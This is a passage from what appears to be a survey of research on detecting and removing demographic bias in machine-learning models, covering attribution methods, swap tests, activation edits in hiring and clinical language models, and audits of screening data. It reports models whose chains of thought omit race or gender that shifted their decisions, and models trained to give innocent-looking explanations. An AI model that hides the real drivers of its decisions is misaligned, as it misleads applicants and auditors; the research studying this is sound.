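An easier way to look for bias is to ask the model about it. After each of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on comments about race, the researchers asked it whether stereotypes or biases had influenced its answer. The answer was yes 86 times. Those 86 predictions were much fairer than the rest, with an average unfairness of 0.065 points against 2.59.

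GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judged the same predictions better. The 399 it flagged averaged 4.42 points of unfairness, against 2.35 for the others. The researchers compared both models with a simple rule that flags the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores (by length). Those 2,000 predictions averaged 5.02 points, and the other 2,000 averaged 0.09. The gradient rule caught about 98% of all the unfairness, while GPT-OSS-120B caught about 17%. The rule flagged five times as many predictions, but they were also more unfair on average.

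Qwen3-4B was more informative when the researchers asked it to list the five words that had most influenced its decision. Its predictions averaged 3.55 points of unfairness when it listed a group word and 1.49 when it didn't. The gradient rule still separated the two kinds of prediction far better.

### How much of the agreement is built in

Occlusion and the swap test are nearly the same experiment: occlusion deletes the group word, the swap test replaces it, and both record the change in probability. If deleting "Muslim" from the comment about the neighbours lowers its probability from 70% to 59%, the occlusion score is 11 points, close to the unfairness of 10. The two results differ widely when a model reacts equally to any mention of religion. If the comment scored 70% whichever religion it named, deleting the word would still lower the probability by 11 points, but the unfairness would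 be zero. A high correlation between occlusion scores and unfairness therefore shows mainly that such equal reactions did not dominate the data.

Gradients' success may partly reflect how unsure the model was, though it looks like better evidence because gradients don't delete anything. If a swap moves a model's log-odds, the scale on which many models add up evidence, by 0.2, the probability changes by about 5 points when the model was at 50% but by only about 0.2 points when it was at 99%. The gradient of the probability is also about 25 times smaller at 99%, for every word in the comment. A high gradient score on "Muslim" may then partly mean that the model was unsure, and a swap changes unsure predictions most. Wang and colleagues report that raw scores worked better than normalized ones, which fits this explanation. A simple control would be to flag the half of the predictions closest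 to 50% and see how much of the unfairness they contain.

To calculate reliance, an auditor needs a list of the words that name each group. With that list and access to the model, she can run the swap test directly, which for race takes one extra run per comment. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took about 4.2 seconds per comment and gradients about 0.24 seconds. Explanations have an advantage over the swap test mainly where a convincing swap is hard to write, for example in a comment about a particular event in one group's history.

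The word list does not have to be complete. For gender, the full list had 222 words for each sex, but detection hardly weakened when the researchers calculated reliance from a handful of pronouns and still measured unfairness with the full list. However, someone still had to decide to look for gender bias.

### Detection without measured faithfulness

Wang and colleagues tested whether the most faithful explanation methods are also the best at finding bias. They measured faithfulness with two erasure tests. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept. A faithful attribution should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

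Neither faithfulness score predicted how well a method detected bias. On BERT, a method called DecompX did best on both, with a comprehensiveness of 16.1, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Occlusion without signs had the highest correlation, 0.66, even though its comprehensiveness of 0.8 was almost the worst. The researchers advise against using faithfulness results to choose a method for fairness work.

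This does not show that a false explanation can expose discrimination, because the low score comes from how the test uses the ranking. Ordinary occlusion, which keeps the signs, had a comprehensiveness of 13.2, and the version without signs contains the same numbers, which are just as accurate. Dropping the signs mixes words that made the verdict more likely with words that made it less likely, so masking the top-ranked words pushes the model both ways and the effects cancel. The erasure tests also evaluate the scores of all the words in a comment, while the search for bias uses only one or two.

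The researchers also showed six annotators explanations for 48 predictions on comments about race and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when the explanations were occlusion scores without signs, 0.40 with attention and 0.25 with SHAP. The annotators found explanations from a gradient method easiest to interpret, but the correlation for that method was only 0.12. So a plausible explanation could be a poor guide to bias even for people who were looking for it. These figures are rough because there were only six annotators. The study also had no condition without explanations, so we don't know how well people would have done from the comments alone.

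### Choosing and retraining models

A company with several candidate models wants to know which is the fairest. For each older model, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary version and six versions that engineers might produce to reduce bias, for instance by balancing the training data. For each chat model, they compared four prompts. They ranked the candidates by average reliance on sensitive words in one set of comments, then checked the ranking against average unfairness in another set.

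No attribution method ranked the candidates reliably. Measuring unfairness directly on the first set of comments did better in almost every case, and it put the four prompts in the right order. This is expected, because it measures the same quantity twice. Direct measurement also takes less computation than most of the explanations, so a company has no reason to use explanations to rank candidates.

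The researchers suggest that scores that work within a model fail between models because the methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave. A gradient has no fixed unit across models. If model A's scores on group words run from 0 to 0.1 and model B's from 0 to 0.5, the highest scores may still mark each model's most biased predictions, yet B may be the fairer model. A regulator who compared two lenders by their models' average attribution to race would have the same problem.

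The results were even worse for differences in accuracy and error rates between groups. Neither reliance nor the direct measurement on the first set predicted the ranking on the second set better than chance. Explanations therefore helped to detect only the kind of bias that a swap test measures, and the experiment offers little support for using them to predict gaps between groups.

Explanations proved more useful during training. The researchers added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

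loss = task loss + α × average reliance on sensitive words

The number α sets the weight of the penalty on reliance. The researchers chose it using a score that combined accuracy and fairness. With most of the attribution methods they tried, the penalty improved several measures of fairness with little loss of accuracy. Penalizing reliance as measured by one version of Integrated Gradients reduced BERT's average unfairness on race from 3.6 points to 3.0. The difference between the groups in missed toxic comments fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, but the difference in harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from 1.0 to 3.3. Accuracy fell by one point at most.

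Combining the penalty with older methods brought average unfairness close to zero, in one case to 0.000. Readers need the model's accuracy to interpret that figure, because a model that gave every comment the same score would also have zero unfairness.

Dimanov and colleagues had warned that penalizing an explanation might only teach a model to produce innocent explanations, so Wang and colleagues repeated the detection experiment on the retrained models. Occlusion and most of the gradient scores based on length still tracked unfairness about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially on models trained with a penalty on attention. An auditor should therefore avoid the method that the developer used in training, or at least try another one too. Someone who set out to hide bias, rather than reduce it as these researchers wanted to, might do better at fooling the remaining methods.

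### When the tester does not know what to look for

The hate-speech experiment began with a list of sensitive words, but discrimination often works through signals that nobody has listed. Earlier research by Sap and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that hate-speech detectors were biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no word that names a race, so an auditor would have no sensitive word's score to check.

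Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with images. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag one hospital prints on its images. They examine whether explanations can warn her.

The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, for example, the model estimated age from X-rays of hands, and all the X-rays of children before puberty carried the tag. The researchers then added the signal to other images and measured how often the model switched its prediction to the class paired with that signal. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time for a planted signal,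 and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This check is a swap test, and they judged the explanations against its results.

For images, an attribution is a heat map that marks the pixels that supposedly mattered. The researchers compared maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. In the hand X-rays, they obtained these results for four attribution methods:

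| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Spurious model against normal model, on images without the tag | 0.35 to 0.75 |

An engineer who suspected the tag and looked at tagged images would see it highlighted in the model's maps. But the maps would also highlight it, somewhat less, for a model that ignored it, so she could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. If she had only untagged images, Adebayo and colleagues conclude, the maps would not alert her. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps did differ on those images, with similarity scores below 0.4, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. That difference is little help to someone who has only one model. For the blurred background,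 all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's prediction responds to a concept the user defines with examples, such as images with the tag. TCAV confirmed that models relied on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the user tested only medically relevant concepts, the results gave no sign that anything was wrong.

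An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave a similar picture. They saw a model that identified dog breeds and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers told some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. These were the median ratings of the spurious models:

| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
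|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the model. The explanations still had some effect on people who were not warned, whose median rating fell from 4 to 3. For heat maps and TCAV, this was also one point below the rating for a normal model. People who saw influential training images gave both kinds of model a 3, so they were just as wary of the normal one.

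In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contained more information than these results suggest. They objected to the similarity measure, which in their test scored heat maps of pure noise at 0.965 and perfect heat maps at 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of noise scored almost zero, so the score seems to depend heavily on how researchers apply the measure.

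Instead of the measure, Cardozo and colleagues used a second machine-learning model, a classifier, to tell spurious models from normal ones by their explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Guessing would be right half the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was almost always right even for pictures that lacked the planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing odd in the heat map.

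This answers the claim that the explanations contain no information, but it does not help the engineer much. The judge had been given 70 models with the same fault it was looking for. A regulator could copy the method if she had 70 lending models that she knew discriminated through postcodes and 70 that she knew did not, all built on the same data, but she would then already know which signal to look for.

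These experiments used tags, stripes and simple shapes rather than people and loan records, so their rates don't carry over to discrimination. The underlying problem still applies, because a proxy can go unsuspected, like the hospital tag, and an explanation that lists it among twenty other inputs will not mark it as suspicious. An outcome audit is better suited to this problem because it can reveal a gap between groups before anyone knows which input causes it.

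### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation method may also describe a model well for one group and badly for another. Popoola and Sheppard criticize much research for assuming that explanations are equally good for all groups. Two studies from 2022, *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* by Balagopalan and colleagues and *Fairness via Explanation Quality* by Dai and colleagues, tested this assumption and found that explanations were less accurate for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard attribute such differences to how the data represent each group, a mismatch between the explanation method and the model, and differences in what people can do with the explanation they receive.

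When explanations are less accurate for one group than for another, an audit that relies on them can understate how much discrimination the first group suffers relative to the second. Suppose a lender has wrongly refused 100 people in group A and 100 in group B because of their group. If the explanations reveal 90 of the cases in A and 60 of those in B, an auditor who counts them will report that A suffers one and a half times as much discrimination as B. She will also leave 40 people in B without a remedy, compared with 10 in A.

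Averages hide this problem. In the hate-speech experiment, the best methods had statistically significant correlations in every combination of group and verdict, or in all but one. An auditor can't tell from a method's average which combination failed, or whether the same group fared worst each time. She would need separate figures for each group, as she would for a surrogate's fidelity.

### Mapping where unfair decisions cluster

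Some recent methods work in the reverse order, first finding unfair decisions with swap tests and then producing an explanation of where those decisions occur.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Remi. It pairs each applicant with a counterpart from another group, runs the decision program on both, and labels the pair fair if the outcomes match and unfair if they differ. It then fits a decision tree to predict the label and turns the branches that lead to unfair pairs into if-then rules.

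One example is a small hiring program with a known fault. The program sees only an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose experience minus college rank is greater than −5. In the simulated population, members of one ethnic group have 5 added to their college rank. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −3 and is hired. An otherwise identical applicant from the group has a college ranked 21st, scores −8 and is rejected.

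Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 such pairs, and its 97 rules covered 98% of them. One rule, covering 301 pairs, picks out applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked about 15th to 17th. Their counterparts would have attended colleges ranked about 18th to 23rd. This rule is more useful than a score for "college rank" because it identifies the people the program treats unfairly and gives a possible reason. Using the rules as guardrails, which block or change decisions in the affected regions, reduced the number of unfair pairs to 2. On neural networks, which had no fault written in beforehand, guardrails removed 40% to 70% of the unfair decisions.

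An earlier tool, HyFair, looks for the inputs where a model's scores vary most as race, sex and age change. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* that an ordinary swap test compares two versions of a person, although there may be dozens of combinations of these traits. HyFair runs the model on every combination, holding everything else about the person fixed, and counts the clearly different scores. It starts with a mathematical solver, which either finds a pair that the model treats differently or proves that none exists. No sample of explanations can provide such a proof. If the solver finds a pair, HyFair searches nearby inputs at random for worse cases.

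HyFair was tested on a model trained on census income data, with 90 combinations of protected attributes. The worst person it found received about 18 distinct scores, averaged over repeated runs. Only about 4 of some 2,245 unfair cases reached the maximum of 19. The researchers then used a decision tree to describe when the model behaved this way and to correct it, which reduced the unfair cases to about 770. The number of distinct scores is a better measure of how arbitrary a model is than of how much harm it does. For example, a model that gave every man a score of 0.9 and every woman 0.1 would produce only two distinct scores.

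Both tools use the swap test to detect discrimination and the explanation to describe who is affected, so they have the same requirements as the swap test. HyFair requires a model that takes the protected attributes as inputs. Remi can also handle a proxy, as it did with the hiring program, but only because the researchers told it that ethnicity adds 5 to college rank. In a real company, someone would have to estimate that effect, and a low estimate would hide some of the unfair decisions. For example, an applicant with 14 years of experience from the 16th-ranked college is hired. If the effect is estimated at 2, her counterpart comes from the 18th-ranked college, scores −4 and is also hired, so the pair looks fair. With the true effect of 5, the counterpart scores −7 and is refused.

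## Finding and removing demographic information inside language models

A language model that screens résumés can infer a candidate's likely race or sex from a first name, a pronoun or a college club. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for this inference, change it, and see whether the model's decision changes.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, each activation has 2,048 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for a direction, a set of weights with one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the activation's projection, or its position along the direction. If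 résumés with women's names usually fall toward one end and résumés with men's names toward the other, the direction carries information about sex.

A model may not use all the information that a researcher can read from its activations when it makes a decision. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first rises with a candidate's experience, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the rest of the model computes the score as 3 × the first number, the researcher can read every candidate's sex without error, but sex doesn't affect anyone's score. If the rest of the model also adds the second number, every woman gains a point. The activations are identical in both cases, so the researcher can't distinguish the two models by reading them. The researcher can distinguish them with an intervention, by changing the second number from 1 to 0, running the rest of the model and checking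 whether the score changes.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise by averaging a model's activations on sentences in which a user claims long experience, then subtracting the average for sentences written by beginners. They then asked three small models work-related questions, adding a phrase such as "I'm a woman". Mentioning race or gender shifted the activations along the expertise direction but hardly changed the reading level of the answers.

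The shift might not affect decisions, so they also pushed the activations along the same direction while the models screened résumés. Gemma-2-2B hired 50% of candidates without a push, 75% after a push towards expertise and 25% after a push away from it. Changing the expertise score can therefore change decisions, but showing that the differences between groups are large enough to do so would require pushes of the same size as those differences. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models trained for safety encode unfair preferences that their direct answers do not show.

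### Bias that appears with a realistic prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025) conducted the most detailed study of this kind for hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They ran a swap test on 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate.

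Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, these seemed to work, and the racial gap in the four open models was below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 points then appeared despite the instructions not to discriminate. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

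The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description and asked for only a yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. An employer who tested one version of the prompt would therefore learn little about how a model would treat applicants under another version.

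All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages on diversity in Meta's description were the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those passages. In a later experiment in Japan, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*) had five models rate Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names also scored higher there, by 0.16 points on average, and telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention one proposed explanation, that training on human feedback overcorrects for older patterns that favoured men.

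Removing names does not solve the problem, because other details can reveal race. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés about membership of a college's alumni technology network. They chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities, either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also examines demographic bias from small cultural details in anonymised résumés.

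Karvonen and Marks checked whether the commercial models' chains of thought mentioned race or gender in the settings where the models were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which has special training in reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in one direction.

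In one of these pairs, the candidate was named "Tamika Williams" in one version and "Todd Baker" in the other. Both chains of thought listed the candidate's long experience, engineering degree and military background as strengths and the résumé's format as a weakness. The model recommended interviewing Williams, citing skills that would transfer to a private company. It rejected Baker, citing a background mainly in government and the military. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who read it alone.

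### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations so that the later layers would receive less information about race and gender. They calculated the directions from invented scenarios for decisions such as hiring and lending, then tested the edit on the real résumés. For race, the procedure at each layer was:

1. Average the activations for texts about white people, giving r₊, and for texts about Black people, giving r₋.
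2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Project both averages onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. Replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v,u⟩ is the projection of v onto u.

They did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer and every token.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the averages are r₊ = (7, 5) and r₋ = (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (6, 4), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the standard deviations. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages project onto u as 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and their midpoint is b = 4.8.

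A résumé with a white name has the activation (7.5, 3.5). Its projection is 7.3, which is 2.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2) and leaves (6, 1.5). The same résumé with a Black name has the activation (4.5, −0.5). Its projection is 2.3, which is 2.5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds (1.5, 2) and again leaves (6, 1.5). The later layers receive the same activation for both versions.

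The edit makes the two versions identical only because they differed solely along u. If the version with the Black name had started at (5.3, −1.1), its projection would also have been 2.3, but the edit would have moved it to (6.8, 0.9). Later layers could still use the difference between that and (6, 1.5). The group averages also remain apart, at (4.96, 2.28) and (3.04, 3.72), because dividing by the standard deviations turned u away from the line between them. Earlier work that Karvonen and Marks cite shows that making the averages identical stops any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. Their edit does not guarantee this. They say they wanted to neutralize the attribute's influence on decisions, not delete the concept, so the test is whether the decisions change.

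The edit reduced bias in all four open models. According to the paper's abstract, the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, although one chart caption has "typically below 2.5%". The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the texts used to find the direction had signalled race through names, not colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges and were not just responding to prestige.

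To measure the cost, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also reported how many candidates each model accepted with realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
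| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. If two groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more people from the group with the lower rate would raise the average by 6 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

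### Whether an edit works on other prompts

An earlier, less successful attempt, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. One instruction to be fair more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring, and several others led it to reject every applicant.

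They measured bias by giving the model each applicant's qualifications four times, each time with a name from a different group, and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), multiplied by 100. The result is 0 if all four decisions match, about 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two-two. The bias score is the average of these results over all applicants.

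The researchers searched for a subspace, a set of directions taken together, that controlled how race affected the decision, rather than comparing group averages. They copied this part of the activation from one applicant to another and checked whether the model then made the decision it would have made if the second applicant had the first one's name. In the best case for admissions, the decisions matched 85% of the time. Because the researchers tested each candidate subspace by intervening on it, the search identifies information that the model uses. When they replaced the contents of Gemma's subspace with the average over all races, the bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring.

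After the edit, Gemma's decision still depended on the name for about 11% to 12% of applicants. Its bias score of 5.3 is an average over all applicants, with each affected applicant scoring 43 to 50. Some gained from a Black name and others from a white one, so the effects mostly cancelled in the hiring rates, which were nearly equal, at 66% to 67.5% for all four groups. Karvonen and Marks measured bias as a difference in rates, so their low figures could also reflect opposite effects that cancelled.

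Nguyen and Tan also took a subspace they had found in admissions and tried it in three other settings:

| Setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

Only the first result is a real success. With the bulleted list, Gemma rejected nearly everyone, which automatically lowers the bias score. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the subspace, so targeting the subspace added little. The edit was less effective on LLaMA, where it reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring and did not carry over to other settings.

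The studies differ in too many ways to say why one edit worked on new prompts and the other mostly didn't. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed one direction for each attribute at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan changed about a quarter of Gemma's activation dimensions (500), at one layer and only at the last token. An employer would have to retest any edit on its own prompts and check that the model still accepted a sensible number of applicants.

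### Sparse autoencoders

To calculate a direction from group averages, researchers need to know which groups to compare. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations alone. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe them as networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In symbols, this is

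activation ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty that keeps most f values at zero. For a nurse's biography, the active features might include one for hospitals and another for feminine pronouns. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can also set its f to zero and see how the output changes.

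Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this method to repair a classifier that identified people's occupations from their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could learn to label them all correctly by recognising sex instead of occupation. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

To find the cause, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, which left 67 important features. They read examples for each one, judged that 55 had nothing to do with the occupation, and set those to zero. One of the 55, for instance, promoted words associated with women. The results on the balanced test were:

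| Classifier | Occupation correct | Output matches sex | Occupation correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored sex would match the person's sex about 50% of the time on this test. Removing the features brought the match close to that level, and retraining on the original unbalanced data then brought the classifier very near to one trained on balanced data. The researchers made the repair without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues say the method works even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. Someone must still recognise the signal when reading the features, though, which is easier for sex than for a proxy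 nobody suspects.

The model had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the bias was as strong as it could be. Larger models have many more features, so estimating every feature's effect takes much more computation. Yin and colleagues reduce the computation by fitting regressions to recorded activations. This shows which features vary together, but because it does not intervene on the model, a researcher would still have to remove a feature to confirm its effect.

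### Race in clinical models

Medicine is a harder test because sex and race can be medically relevant in one task and irrelevant in the next. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the model OLMo-7B to invent patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Women made up 98% of the invented patients, compared with about 64% of real American patients. When the researchers copied the activation for "Male" from another prompt into a single layer, at twice its normal strength or more, all the invented patients were men. Changing a patient's race was harder, but it worked better when they altered several neighbouring layers at once, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

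In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the same problem. They gave hospital discharge notes to two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature for African-American identity, which also responded to text about cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

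They increased this feature's activation while asking the models whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk of belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race did not appear as a reason in any chain of thought. The experiment shows that the feature affects the answer, but not necessarily that race does. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with police, so increasing it may have introduced the concept of violence independently of race.

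Removing the feature helped when the models invented patients. These are the percentages of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition and model | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, smaller model | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension, smaller model | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, larger model | 99% | 84% | 73% |

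The method mostly failed on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether she was at risk of a condition, or deciding whether to give pain medication. When the researchers changed only the patient's stated race, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" shifted by a statistically significant amount in all five comparisons. Removing seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one changed the models' preferences by at most 2.9%. The difference between Black and white patients stayed the same in three comparisons and shrank slightly in two. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five comparisons but overcorrected in the fifth.

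An auditor who looked only at the race features would have concluded that race hardly mattered, but the swap test had already shown that it did. A failed removal can therefore mean that the researchers removed the wrong features. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that models may mix race with clinical concepts in complex tasks, in which case removing all traces of race could also remove medical information the models need.

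### Obstacles for an auditor

Labels on features can be wrong. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature described in a public database as being about vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, supposedly about building highways, responded to blood flow and dialysis, apparently because of the word "bypass". An auditor who searched such a database for features about race could miss the relevant ones or remove harmless ones. Ahsan and Wallace recommend relabelling features using text from the field in question.

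Editing activations also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so Karvonen and Marks could repair the four open models but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out that employers who use such models through a company's servers have few options beyond giving the model instructions and removing names. In the Japanese study, removing names eliminated nearly all of the preference for women, but GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the redacted résumés.

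Most editing methods also require researchers to name the attribute first. Karvonen and Marks studied only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so their results don't cover age, disability or religion. Newer methods that remove more than straight-line directions have the same requirement. The one in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, needs a label for the attribute on every training text. The requirement is looser for sparse autoencoders and for automated searches for factors that models don't mention, such as the one in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026).

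Even a successful edit does not show that a model's decisions are fair. The hiring experiments compare two versions of one résumé, but real candidates from different groups have different résumés. Like the lender's postcode rule, an edited model could pass every swap test and still leave a large gap between groups. For example, it could reject anyone with a long break in employment when more women than men have taken one.

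## Audits of systems in use and legal duties to explain

Experiments with edited résumés show how a model treats two versions of the same person. Finding out how a system treats real applicants requires comparing the decisions they received, and companies rarely share those records. Researchers and journalists have still obtained them in hiring, health care and criminal justice.

### Four million job applications

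*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers are unlikely to consider applicants without a recommendation, since a position attracts 2,404 applications on average.

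The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, which comes from the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces American employment discrimination law. It compares each group with the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the rate for Black applicants to the rate for white applicants was about 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had already published similar pooled results.

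However, the guidelines apply the rule to one job at a time, and pooling jobs can hide one that fails. Suppose two employers each receive 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. The first employer's model recommends 60 from each group. The second's recommends 60 from A and 40 from B, a ratio of 0.67, which fails. Together, the two models recommend 120 of 200 applicants from A and 100 of 200 from B, a ratio of 0.83, which passes.

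Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 of the 772 positions with enough data. Some positions will fail by chance when there are hundreds of tests, so the researchers applied a standard correction, which left 82. These are the corrected results:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
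| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
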